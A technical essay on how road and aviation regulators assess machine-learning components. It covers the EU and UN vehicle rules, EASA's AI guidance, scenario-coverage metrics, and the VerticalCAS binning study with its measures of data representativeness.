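Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set the European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. It sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities should use. It also sets criteria for simulator results and for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant scenarios and hazards. Manufacturers must also report specified data from vehicles in use.

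These rules give an authority more fixed reference points than a safety case alone, but they still needed explanation. The European Commission (2025) published a first interpretation in 2024 and two additions in 2025. The second addition covers the ODD and the tests that authorities run themselves.

### Standards for scenarios and for data

ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, describes how to use scenarios to evaluate the safety of automated driving at Level 3 and above. Testers look for what can go wrong in perceiving the surroundings, responding to traffic and controlling the vehicle. In the cut-in, spray might hide the other car from a camera, that car might leave too small a gap, or the wet road might lengthen the braking distance. Testers can then combine these problems, so they do not depend entirely on recorded crashes for ideas.

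The standard focuses on collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. In the earlier cut-in, the vehicle had about one second to start braking. If a competent, careful driver would need 1.2 seconds, that driver would also hit the car, so a collision would not by itself show that the automated vehicle was worse than the driver. The result depends partly on the reaction time assumed for the reference driver, which the testers have to justify.

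BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* gives guidance on the design, testing and post-deployment monitoring of Level 3 and 4 features, but it does not specify which images to collect for a lane detector.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills much of that gap. It supplements the road standards on electronic faults (ISO 26262) and on systems that are unsafe even when nothing has broken (ISO 21448). Developers derive requirements for the AI component and its data sets from the vehicle's safety requirements. They then analyse how flaws in the data could lead to unsafe outputs, and verify and maintain each data set as they would other parts of the product.

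For the motorway feature, a requirement to stay in lane at night in the rain would lead to a requirement for images of wet, faded lane lines under headlights. This is close to what EASA asks for in aviation. The main difference is that a manufacturer can cite ISO/PAS 8800 in a safety case but has no general duty to use it.

UN experts are discussing whether regulators should go further. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" to close a gap between AI and current rules. It would require manufacturers to have processes for their data, models, testing and updates, but would not add AI tests for each product. An authority would know that a company checks its data sets, but not necessarily whether the data for a particular lane detector include enough rain.

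### What EASA asks for

In Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper* (2024), EASA asks developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model is robust and generalises well enough. The paper is guidance and not yet law, but companies can use it to plan a certification project. Each objective has a code for the stage of work it belongs to, and the table follows the take-off model through these stages.

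| Stage | What the developer has to show | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations (objective CO-04) | Who uses the system, for which tasks and in which OD | A pilot receives advice during take-off, including when the system is degraded |
| Requirements (including DA-04) | What the constituent and its data must satisfy within the ODD | Mach 0 to 0.4, altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 ft, and data for the relevant combinations |
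| Data management (including DM-07 and DM-08) | That the data meet these requirements and are complete and representative | Enough take-offs from high airports, in proportions that match the intended operation |
| Learning (including LM-16) | That the trained model meets its requirements throughout its ODD | Good performance on test data, including edge and corner cases |

EASA also asks for operational scenarios in the concept of operations. It defines one as a sequence of actions that responds to a triggering event and aims to complete a task. For example, a pilot might reject a take-off after a warning. Triggering events would be familiar to road engineers, but EASA's scenarios describe how people and the system share the work. Most of the detailed evidence about the model comes later, from data.

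EASA specifies properties that the OD and ODD must have but lets developers choose the format and method for defining them (Werner, 2025, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*). Two companies could therefore describe the same domain at very different levels of detail. A coarse description makes completeness easier to show because there are fewer combinations to cover, but it may hide gaps.

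### Which functions EASA will accept

Aviation engineers assign each part of an aircraft an assurance level based on the worst effect of its failure. Level A is for failures that could be catastrophic, B for hazardous ones, C for major ones and D for minor ones. EASA will initially accept supervised learning only up to Level C. For unsupervised learning, where the training examples aren't labelled with correct outputs, the limit is Level D.

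Engineers can sometimes give a component a lower assurance level if an independent component protects against the same failure. EASA does not allow such reductions inside an ML constituent. Otherwise, a developer could add a backup to a Level B function, reclassify the learned part as Level C and avoid the limit. The model must also be frozen when EASA approves it, so it cannot keep learning in flight.

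EASA attributes the limits to its lack of operating experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet the hardest objectives. Regulation No. 185, by contrast, covers the whole task of driving, where a mistake can kill people, and applies to buses and lorries as well as cars. Aviation regulators ask for more detailed evidence about data than road regulators do, but for now they accept it only for less critical functions.

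### From guidance to aviation rules

In November 2025, EASA began consulting on NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that would turn its work on AI into formal specifications. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include Article 10, which requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their intended purpose.

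Completeness and representativeness would thus have a basis in law as well as in engineering guidance. The Act does not apply these requirements directly to aircraft, but legislators must take them into account when they write aviation rules. It contains a similar provision for approving road vehicles, so future EU vehicle rules may also require developers to show more about their data.

EASA's slides on NPA 2025-07 show that the proposal keeps some of the *Concept Paper*'s objectives as they are and moves others, such as those on relying too heavily on AI, to the part on human factors. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second notice for 2026. The general specifications will need further rules before they apply in each area of aviation.

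In June 2026, EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 3 of the *Concept Paper* and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules or logic), and systems that operate under remote supervision or with no user present.

An ODD based only on data sets will be harder to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions in an environment, usually a simulator, and receiving rewards. The training data depend on what the model tries, so a model that learns early to avoid steep descents will collect few examples of them, even if the ODD includes them. Developers would have to examine which situations the simulator can produce and which ones the model reached. Issue 2 already allowed for this by referring to the completeness and representativeness of "data or scenarios".

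When a system on an aircraft leaves its ODD, it can hand control to a pilot if one is on board. Otherwise, another part of the aircraft must take over, and the developer has to define and test that part's domain too.

### The aviation standard still in preparation

EASA's objectives describe what to achieve, and industry standards usually describe how to do it. The standard for machine learning is meant to be ED-324/ARP6983, from the two committees behind the proposal by Kaakai and colleagues. Its 2025 draft covers supervised learning for models that do not change in service, up to assurance level C. These limits match the limits on what EASA is initially willing to accept for supervised learning.

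The standard was still a draft in early December 2026, so the committees could still change the text, including how it treats the data categories. European developers will encounter the category names in EASA's guidance even if the standard changes. No binding rule yet requires developers to sort data into all six categories, so a company that does so now is following a proposal that regulators may not adopt in full.

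### Where the evidence differs

Road and aviation regulators both expect developers to state the domain first, connect their evidence to it and continue monitoring in service. Both also examine how the company works. They differ mostly in what they examine.

| | UN road rules | EASA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the evidence | Driving by the whole vehicle | The AI-based system and each ML constituent |
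| Domain | ODD of a driving feature | OD of the system, refined into an ODD for the constituent |
| Main tests | Scenarios in simulators, on tracks and on roads | Model tests on separate data, plus tests of the system |
| Evidence about data sets | Mostly left to the manufacturer's safety case | Objectives on completeness and representativeness |

Suppose a car and a landing aid each contain a camera model that often fails when the sun is low over wet ground. The car also has radar, which detects the vehicles that the camera misses. The car could therefore pass every low-sun scenario, and its manufacturer could truthfully claim that it drives safely in those conditions. The defect in the model might never be found, and it could become dangerous if a later version of the car had no radar.

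Under EASA's guidance, the developer of the landing aid would have to check the data set for low sun and wet ground and test the model under those conditions. This would expose the defect even if another instrument made the landing safe. However, good results for the model would not show that the complete system warns the pilot in time.

The two kinds of evidence become harder to separate when a single model does all the driving, from interpreting camera images to deciding when to brake. The vehicle's ODD and the model's ODD are then almost the same, and there are few separate components to examine. At a UN meeting in October 2026, Japan pointed out that such end-to-end systems give little insight into their decisions and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. It proposed that the drafting group first identify the issues, then consider specific requirements for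 these systems, then amend the rules where necessary.

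## Whether tests can cover the whole domain

Road and aviation regulators both want evidence that testing has left no dangerous gap in the ODD. The most convincing evidence would be the percentage of conditions tested, but calculating it requires knowing how many different conditions there are. According to *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024), a useful measure of coverage should also make 100% achievable in practice. Kilometres driven don't work as a measure because there is no total to divide by. Counting concrete scenarios doesn't work either, because a tester can always create another by changing a speed slightly.

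### Two questions about recorded driving

Developers often collect scenarios from recordings of real traffic. De Gelder and colleagues ask how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and how much of the recorded driving the catalogue of scenarios covers. If the catalogue has no entry for a lorry reversing on the hard shoulder, no one will turn that event into a test, even if a camera filmed it.

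To answer the first question, they sort scenarios into categories, such as cut-ins, and label them with tags that come from the ODD, such as "lorry". The coverage is

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N) / (n × T × C)

Here T is the number of tags, C is the number of categories, and N is how often a particular tag occurs in a particular category. The developer chooses n, the number of examples wanted for each pairing of tag and category. Examples beyond n do not raise the score.

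De Gelder and colleagues applied this to HighD, a set of drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. They used 10 categories and 18 tags, which gives 180 pairings. The rarest pairing occurred 12 times, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, their counts give 96.6%.

A perfect score here does not mean that the tests cover the whole domain. None of the 18 tags described weather or light, so the score does not measure coverage of rain, for example. The formula also pairs each tag with a category but never with another tag. Even with tags for rain and darkness, a collection with ten cut-ins in rain and ten at night could still score perfectly without including any on a rainy night.

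The simplest measure of coverage is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. For HighD, it was about 75%. In the remaining moments, either no vehicle's behaviour matched any of the ten categories or no other vehicle was nearby. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise the figure to 100%. A category called "driving on a motorway" would do the same, but it would describe almost nothing, as de Gelder and colleagues point out.

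A stricter version counts the nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario. It reached 100% only for vehicles less than 10 m ahead in the same lane. Developers could add more categories to include the others, but rare categories have few recordings for each tag, so this would lower the score on the first question. De Gelder and colleagues do not say how high either score should be.

### Combining conditions

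To find untested combinations of conditions, such as a rainy night, testers have to count the possible combinations. Wiesbrock notes that the car industry makes wide use of the classification tree method, in which testers divide each input into a few classes and combine them. The number of combinations doubles with each added independent yes-or-no feature, so ten features give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million.

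Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) reduced this number in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* by arranging features in a tree, so that a lane change, for example, can occur only on a road with several lanes. They then simulated 1,104 hours of city driving, split it into 113,767 segments, and counted how many of the possible classes appeared.

| Features in the tree | Classes observed |
|---|---|
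| Road layout and signs | 100% |
| Other traffic | 72% |
| Road layout, signs and other traffic | 48% |
| All features, including weather and time of day | 26% |

The full tree has about 5,000 classes, and 3,702 of them never appeared. Longer simulations would produce the missing classes slowly, because the same traffic situations keep recurring. For the tree in the third row, 15 classes accounted for three-quarters of all segments.

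No one can usefully read a list of 3,702 missing classes, so Schallau and colleagues also searched for pairs of features that never occurred together. They found five, including a stop sign in heavy traffic. An engineer can look into five pairs and decide whether each is impossible or merely rare. The distinction matters because the tree's total is only an upper limit on the number of classes that can occur, and if some cannot, no amount of driving will reach 100% coverage.

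Testers can also design tests from the start to cover every pair of values, which is the usual form of *combinatorial testing*. The cut-in discussed earlier has 200,000 concrete scenarios, but about 100 to 120 well-chosen tests can include every pair at least once. Shinde and colleagues describe such criteria as a manageable substitute, since developers cannot run as many scenarios as the statistics would require. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) states that most coverage arguments consider one factor at a time, or combinations of two or three at most.

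Tests that cover every pair of parameter values can still miss failures that depend on more than two parameters. For example, suppose a car cuts in 8.3 m ahead of a vehicle and is travelling 20 km/h slower. If the vehicle takes 1.1 seconds to start braking, it just avoids a collision when the friction coefficient is 0.8 but hits the car when it is 0.6. This failure depends on both speeds, the gap and the friction, and the tests can include every pair of these values without ever combining all four.

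A combined coverage score can hide untested pairs of conditions. *WM-Cov* (2026) combines the coverage of single conditions and of pairs into one weighted score. If the two have equal weight, a test set that covers all the single conditions but only 60% of the pairs scores 80%. Publishing both figures would be clearer.

### Traffic as a graph

Tags record that a lorry was present but not how the vehicles were arranged. A graph can record the arrangement, with a node for each road user and a link for each relationship, such as "follows" or "drives in the opposite direction". Mühlenstädt and Bause drew 18 small graphs of common situations and had a program search for them in 17,000 real scenes from US cities and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator.

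The 18 patterns covered 62% of the nodes, so many road users did not fit any of them. Comparing the real and simulated scenes was more useful. A car leaving the lane ahead at an intersection appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones, so developers can see what to add to the simulation. However, the recordings of real scenes may themselves omit parts of the ODD.

Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to convert each graph into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes have similar lists. Developers can use these lists to find unusual scenes without drawing any patterns first. But this method can't show what percentage of the ODD has been covered, because there is no total number of possible scenes to compare with.

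Scenario coverage can also describe training data. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) counted how often combinations of nine driving situations occurred in the training data for a model that plans a car's path. They gave each scene a coverage score between 0 and 1 and multiplied it by one minus a complexity score, because a model probably needs more examples of a crowded intersection than of an empty road. The resulting score correlated with a trained planner's performance.

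### Bins and their combinations

With a data-centric ODD, engineers already have a numerical range for each parameter. They can divide each range into intervals, called *bins*, and list every combination of one bin from each parameter. Mathematicians call this list the Cartesian product:

B = B₁ × B₂ × … × Bₙ

A combination is covered if at least one data point falls inside it, and coverage is the number of covered combinations divided by the total. If the take-off ODD has ten bins for speed and ten for altitude, there are 100 combinations. Each further parameter with ten bins multiplies the total by ten, so the six parameters of the runway detector would give a million combinations.

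Checking each parameter separately is much easier but can be very misleading. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) did this in August for simulated flights with VerticalCAS, the climb-or-descend software from the earlier collision-avoidance experiment. The data covered 90% of the bins for relative altitude, 64% for the aircraft's own vertical speed and 100% for the time to closest approach. In April, the same group had checked combinations of these three variables, also in 1.97 million rows of simulation data, and found about 3% coverage. The ranges and bins differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but those differences do not explain such a large gap.

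Some measures don't use bins, but Stefani and colleagues describe problems with these too. Coverage measured with a convex hull doesn't increase when new data land inside the hull, even if they fill a large hole. Another method draws a sphere around each data point and adds up the volumes, which can produce coverage above 100%.

### The VerticalCAS study

The April study by Stefani and colleagues is the most detailed attempt so far to quantify EASA's completeness requirement. They first look for parameters to merge, then for dependencies between parameters, which they use to rule out irrelevant combinations. They then divide the remaining space into bins and count. They consider coverage sufficient only if it reaches 100%.

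VerticalCAS has five variables, too few to need merging. The altitude bins are 30 ft high, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320.

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
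| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | Nine options | 9 | 1 |
| **Combinations** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

Giving two variables a single bin each reduced the total by 99.7%. Stefani and colleagues justify this for the other aircraft's vertical speed by noting that the aircraft flew level in all their scenarios. For the second variable, the previous advice, they argue that it keeps the system from changing its advice every second but does not describe where the aircraft are.

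Two physical constraints then reduced the 192,000 combinations to 76,416. One removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to come into conflict in time, and the other removes those in which they are already moving apart.

| | Before the constraints | After the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Covered by the data | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |

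Coverage fell because the constraints removed 69% of the covered combinations. The rows came from earlier simulations not designed for coverage, so a low figure was to be expected. The more useful result is the list of 74,415 missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulated encounters.

### Deriving the altitude limit

A near mid-air collision, in this study, means that the aircraft pass within 100 ft of each other vertically when they are closest. The other aircraft flies level, so only the pilot's own aircraft can close the vertical gap, at no more than 3,200 ft/min, or 53.3 ft/s. In τ seconds, it can close at most 53.3τ feet. A conflict is therefore possible only if the relative altitude, in feet, is no more than

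h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

With ten seconds left, the limit is 633 ft. If the other aircraft is 900 ft above, the pilot could not reach it in time even by climbing as fast as possible, so that combination can be left out. With about 26 seconds or more left, the limit is at least 1,500 ft, and no altitude in the ODD is excluded.

This formula reproduces the published total. If each bin is judged by its midpoint, the altitude limit keeps 4,776 of the 6,000 combinations of altitude and time, so it removes only about a fifth. The rule about aircraft moving apart then removes half of the rest, because it keeps 16 of the 32 bins for vertical speed. That leaves 4,776 × 16 = 76,416 combinations.

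### Whether the reduction lost dangerous cases

Stefani and colleagues state that the constraints preserve all safety-relevant combinations. This holds for the altitude limit as long as the other aircraft flies level, but not for the second constraint.

The second constraint removes some combinations in which the aircraft are already dangerously close. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 50 ft below the other one and descending at 100 ft/min, with ten seconds left. The constraint removes this combination because the aircraft are moving apart, but ten seconds later they will be only about 67 ft apart, which is still a near mid-air collision. Judged by bin midpoints, and assuming the pilot's vertical speed does not change, the constraint removes about 470 such combinations, a small share of the total. Applying the constraint only to aircraft more than 100 ft apart would keep these combinations.

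The second constraint also assumes that aircraft moving apart will keep moving apart, but the purpose of VerticalCAS is to tell pilots to change their vertical speed. A pilot 300 ft below the other aircraft and descending is safe unless the software wrongly advises a climb, and testers would want to know whether it ever does.

Fixing two variables, as Stefani and colleagues did, divided the number of combinations by 288, whereas the physical constraints divided it by 2.5. Letting both variables vary again would raise the number from 76,416 to about 22 million.

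The altitude limit depends on the other aircraft's vertical speed. If both aircraft can move at 3,200 ft/min, they can close 1,067 ft in ten seconds, and the altitude limit at that point rises from 633 to 1,167 ft. The encounter at 900 ft, which the study leaves out, could then end in a collision. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the limit must use the sum of both speeds if the other aircraft can climb or descend.

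The previous advisory determines which neural network is running. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), who created VerticalCAS, trained a separate network for each of the nine possible previous advisories. Because a single bin merges all nine networks, a combination that a simulated flight reaches while the "do not climb" network is active also counts as covered for the other eight.

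Those networks can differ greatly in safety. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) examined the eight VerticalCAS networks other than the one for "clear of conflict", over their full range of inputs with the other aircraft in level flight. It proved that the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe advice. In one case, the system told the pilot to climb and then reversed its advice, leading to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. When the other aircraft could climb or descend, even the two safe networks failed in some encounters.

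Retraining could change which networks are safe, so these results may not apply to the versions that Stefani and colleagues simulated. The results do show that a tester cannot assume the previous advice is irrelevant to safety. The claim that nothing important was lost applies at best to encounters with a level-flying aircraft, and the 100% target should be qualified in the same way.

### What a covered bin proves

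A combination counts as covered as soon as one data point falls inside it, whether the flight ended safely or in a collision. Coverage therefore shows that the software has operated under those conditions, but not that it gave the right advice. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

Recording whether each test passed would help, but one pass does not show that a network would pass everywhere in the bin. Each bin in the study spans 30 ft, 200 ft/min and one second. If a network gives wrong advice in 3% of a bin, a single randomly placed test has a 97% chance of missing it. Smaller bins reduce the problem but require more tests. Halving the bin widths for all three variables would multiply the number of combinations by eight.

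VerticalCAS can be tested more thoroughly. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reproduce a large table of the correct advice for a grid of situations. They included the other aircraft's vertical speed as an input and used a separate network for each previous advisory. They then checked each network at all 4,053,465 of its grid points, about 36 million in total, and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. Together, the networks and the stored corrections give the correct advice at every grid point.

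A complete check was therefore practical without dropping the two variables, because running a network on one set of numbers takes far less time than simulating a flight. But the check guarantees nothing about situations between the grid points. It also requires a table of correct answers, which does not exist for most learned components, such as those that process camera images.

Checking single inputs also cannot replace simulating flights. Advice that matches the table at every point could still lead to a collision if the table is wrong or the pilot reacts late. Julian and Kochenderfer found that with a three-second delay, their networks could keep reversing their advice until the aircraft came too close, a failure that only a test following the encounter over time would expose.

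### Why bins work poorly for camera images

The inputs to VerticalCAS are a few numbers, which are well suited to division into bins. The method of Stefani and colleagues requires parameters that are continuous or can be put on a scale. For example, "time of day" can be expressed as a level of illumination. The method does not yet handle unordered categories, such as types of runway marking.

Images are much harder to cover. Engineers cannot sensibly put each pixel into bins, so they have to use a description of the scene. For the runway detector, adding ten levels each of brightness and contrast would turn the million combinations into 100 million. Altitudes in the same 30 ft bin are close to each other, but even with these extra levels, two images in the same bin can look completely different. One might show a dry runway in a forest and the other a wet runway beside a city.

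Someone also has to decide which bin each image belongs to. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, set out to sort footage from self-driving cars into 95 types of traffic conflict. People labelled a small set of clips, a vision-language model learned from these labels and labelled many more, and a small model that takes little compute to run learned from the result. The small model can inherit the larger one's mistakes, as Yildiz and colleagues acknowledge. If it mistakes a cyclist's shadow for a cyclist, a conflict type may count as covered when no such conflict took place.

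### The price of a countable domain

The cases to test are easier to count with a data-centric ODD than with a set of scenarios. Once engineers have chosen the parameters, their ranges and the bins, anyone can calculate the number of combinations and list those not yet tested. For a component with a handful of numerical inputs, testers can realistically cover every combination.

Types of scenario can also be counted, as with the 180 pairings for HighD and the roughly 5,000 classes of city driving, but each type still contains infinitely many concrete scenarios. The totals also depend on the separate catalogue of road users' behaviour, which micro-ODDs can shorten but not replace.

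The drawback of using bins is that each data point is a snapshot. Of the five VerticalCAS variables, only the previous advice records what the system did earlier, and Stefani and colleagues dropped it and one other variable to make the total manageable. Driving scenarios include that history, but testers can never say they have run them all.

Developers who report coverage should therefore state what they counted. The VerticalCAS result was 2.62% of the combinations of three variables, at one bin size, with the other aircraft in level flight and the previous advice ignored. Describing it as "2.62% coverage of the ODD" is too broad.

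## Whether the data match what operation will bring

One data point is enough to cover a bin, so a test set with one night landing and 10,000 daytime landings covers both day and night. To be representative, the set must also contain them in the proportions expected in operation. A data-centric ODD specifies these distributions, so engineers can compare their data with them. A road ODD usually lists only the permitted conditions, and engineers estimate the frequencies separately from recorded traffic.

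### How proportions change an error rate

As with the dogs and cats, the measured average depends on the proportions of the test set. Suppose a developer tests a runway detector on 1,000 images:

| Condition | Expected share in operation | Share of the test images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 50% | 60% | 1% |
| Cloudy day | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| Night | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The developer measures an error rate of 2.2%, but the rate in operation will be 3.1%. The test understates the errors by almost a third, even though it includes at least 100 images of every condition. Adding a million images in the same proportions would make the 2.2% estimate more precise but would not correct it.

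If the detector were equally good under all three conditions, their proportions would not affect the result. Developers therefore need the most accurate proportions for the conditions where performance differs most, and they may not know which those are until they run the tests.

A correct average can hide a serious fault. Wiesbrock imagines a system that is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on a railway track. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin but one in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system meets its target. Wiesbrock concludes that the system should have to meet the target for each group separately.

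### Three measures of mismatch

In their August study, Stefani and colleagues compared three ways to measure how far a data set departs from its target distribution. In the formulas below, pᵢ is the target share of bin i, qᵢ is that bin's share of the data, and n is the number of data points.

The *chi-squared test* adds up the squared differences, each divided by the target share:

χ² = n × Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

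For the runway images, this is 1,000 × (0.1² / 0.5 + 0 + 0.1² / 0.2) = 70. If the images were a random sample from the target distribution, the result would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects the data set.

*Cramér's V* removes the effect of the sample size:

V = √(χ² / n)

Here it is √0.07, or 0.26.

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* uses the ratio of the two shares:

D = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

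For the runway images, D = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.6) + 0 + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.047. The divergence is zero if the shares match exactly. Swapping the target and the data would change the result. With the target first, the divergence is most sensitive to conditions that will occur in operation but that the data lack.

EASA does not set limits for these measures, so Stefani and colleagues proposed their own:

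| Rating | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

The runway images are rated "excellent" on divergence but only "moderate" on V. The two rating scales are inconsistent. For small mismatches the divergence is roughly V²/2, so a V of 0.4, which is a fail, corresponds to a divergence of about 0.08, which is good. Neither measure accounts for where the detector makes its errors, so a data set rated "excellent" can still understate the error rate by almost a third.

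### What one empty bin does

If a bin contains no data, qᵢ is zero and the divergence becomes infinite. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by giving every empty bin a share of one in a million. An empty bin that should hold 1% of the data then adds

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) = 0.092

If the other bins share the missing 1% proportionally, they lower the total by 0.01, leaving a divergence of 0.08. One empty bin out of 100 therefore turns a perfect match into a "good" one, and seven empty bins would make it fail.

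The size of this penalty depends on the floor. With a floor of one in a billion, the same bin would add 0.16. Two teams can therefore compare divergences only if they used the same floor, so Stefani and colleagues are right to publish theirs.

### Too little data, then too much

EASA's guidance names the chi-squared test as one way to check representativeness. EASA had tried this kind of test with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in ForMuLA, a 2023 project on a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. The project compared the duration of each flight phase with the bell-shaped distributions in the ODD. According to Stefani and colleagues, the tests could reject data that looked right on a graph, and small data sets and nearly empty bins made the results less reliable. Engineers could change the result by choosing a different significance level, but would have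 to justify the choice.

The August study had the opposite problem, with 1.97 million rows from simulated flights. For a given mismatch, chi-squared grows in proportion to the sample size, so with enough data the test will reject a dataset over a trivial difference. If half the data should fall into each of two bins, a split of 50.1% to 49.9% is enough for the test to reject 1.97 million rows. Conversely, a developer could pass the test by collecting less data. The poorly balanced runway images would pass if there were only 50 of them, because chi-squared would be 3.5.

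Stefani and colleagues demonstrated this with the time to closest approach. It decreases steadily in every encounter, so rows recorded at regular intervals are spread almost evenly. The chi-squared test rejected these data for every number of bins they tried, so they kept only the divergence and Cramér's V.

The test also assumes that data points are independent, but successive rows from the same simulated flight are closely related. An aircraft 200 ft below another will be at nearly the same relative altitude a moment later. The 1.97 million rows therefore contain much less information than the same number of independent rows would.

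### A "fail" and a "good" for the same data

The data came from VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart. Six of the eight parameters are shown here, and the other two were "excellent" on both measures.

| Parameter | Target | Divergence | Published V | V by the stated formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | Normal | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) | 1.67 (fail) |
| Own vertical speed | Normal | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) | 2.35 (fail) |
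| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | Uniform | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) | 0.01 (excellent) |
| Distance | Uniform | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) | 0.21 (moderate) |
| Bearing | Uniform | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) | 2.77 (fail) |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) | 5.54 (fail) |

Relative altitude shows how much coverage and representativeness can differ. The data reached 89.65% of the bins, but most rows were within 500 ft of zero, while the target spread across 2,800 ft in each direction. The divergence was therefore very high, yet the published V was "good".

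Stefani and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the divergence's sensitivity to empty bins, but this cannot account for the numbers. An empty bin also adds its whole target share to V². V is 0.1682, so V² is about 0.028, and at most about 3% of the target could lie in empty bins. With a floor of one in a million, a V this low would allow a divergence of at most about 0.4, well short of 1.0382.

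The most likely explanation is an extra division by the degrees of freedom (the number of bins minus one). The formula in the paper divides χ² by the sample size alone, but the discussion also mentions this second division. With 100 bins, it makes V about ten times smaller. The last column of the table reverses the extra division.

The figures for time to closest approach support this explanation. If V really were 0.0013, χ² would be at most about 4, well below the limit of 123 for 100 bins, and the data would have passed the test. Undoing the extra division gives a χ² of about 330 for the full 1.97 million rows, which fits the reported rejection.

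With the stated formula, every parameter that fails on divergence also fails on V, so the altitude data contain no real example of the two measures disagreeing. Stefani and colleagues would not have accepted those data anyway, because they require every bin to contain at least one data point before either measure counts, and four of the eight parameters did not meet this condition.

### Where the target comes from

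These scores depend on the target distribution as much as on the data. Stefani and colleagues recommend deriving the target distribution from real operations or, if that isn't possible, from representative simulations. If neither is available, engineers can make a statistical assumption with a physical justification or, as a last resort, use expert knowledge or existing standards. They should record the reason for each choice. Stefani and colleagues had no suitable operational data for the case study, so they set the targets from expert knowledge and engineering assumptions.

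This matters most for relative altitude. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters cluster at small altitude differences, so the broad target partly explains the poor score. The simulated data may be closer to real encounters than the target. If so, adding encounters at large altitude differences would improve the score but make the data less representative.

A good score can be equally uninformative. The time to closest approach has a uniform target because it is a countdown recorded at regular intervals. The match shows that the simulations recorded the countdown as expected, but it shows little about which encounters pilots will face.

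An earlier study for EASA, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), also relied on assumed targets. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis examined data for ACAS Xu, which helps drones avoid other aircraft, and assumed that most variables should be spread evenly over their ranges. They did not defend these assumptions because they aimed to show how an expert assessment would work.

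Their verdicts show why a numerical measure is useful:

| Variable | Full range | A quarter of values below | Half below | Three-quarters below | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until loss of vertical separation | 0 to 101 s | 5 s | 40 s | 80 s | Inadequate |
| Distance to the other aircraft | 499 to 185,318 ft | 16,569 ft | 36,656 ft | 56,743 ft | Adequate |

If the values were evenly spread, three-quarters of the times would lie below about 76 s and three-quarters of the distances below about 139,000 ft. The distances are much less evenly spread than the times, yet they were judged better. Either of the measures used in August would have shown this, whether or not the assumed target is a good one.

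Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues summarized the same project in *MLEAP*. They found that no method they tested measured representativeness separately from other properties of the data. They considered the results useful but "fuzzy", and thought experts would still have to interpret them.

### Counting scenarios in recorded traffic

Road engineers need frequencies too, because the risk from a scenario depends on how often it occurs. They estimate the frequency by writing a rule for recognising the scenario, counting the matches in recorded driving and dividing by the hours or kilometres recorded.

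Suppose 1,000 hours of motorway driving contain 4,000 cut-ins, of which 12 leave less than 1.5 seconds to collision. If cut-ins happen independently at a steady rate, the estimate of four cut-ins per hour is accurate to about 3%, but the true rate of close cut-ins could plausibly be between 6 and 21 per 1,000 hours. A scenario that never appears in the recordings could still occur as often as once every 330 hours.

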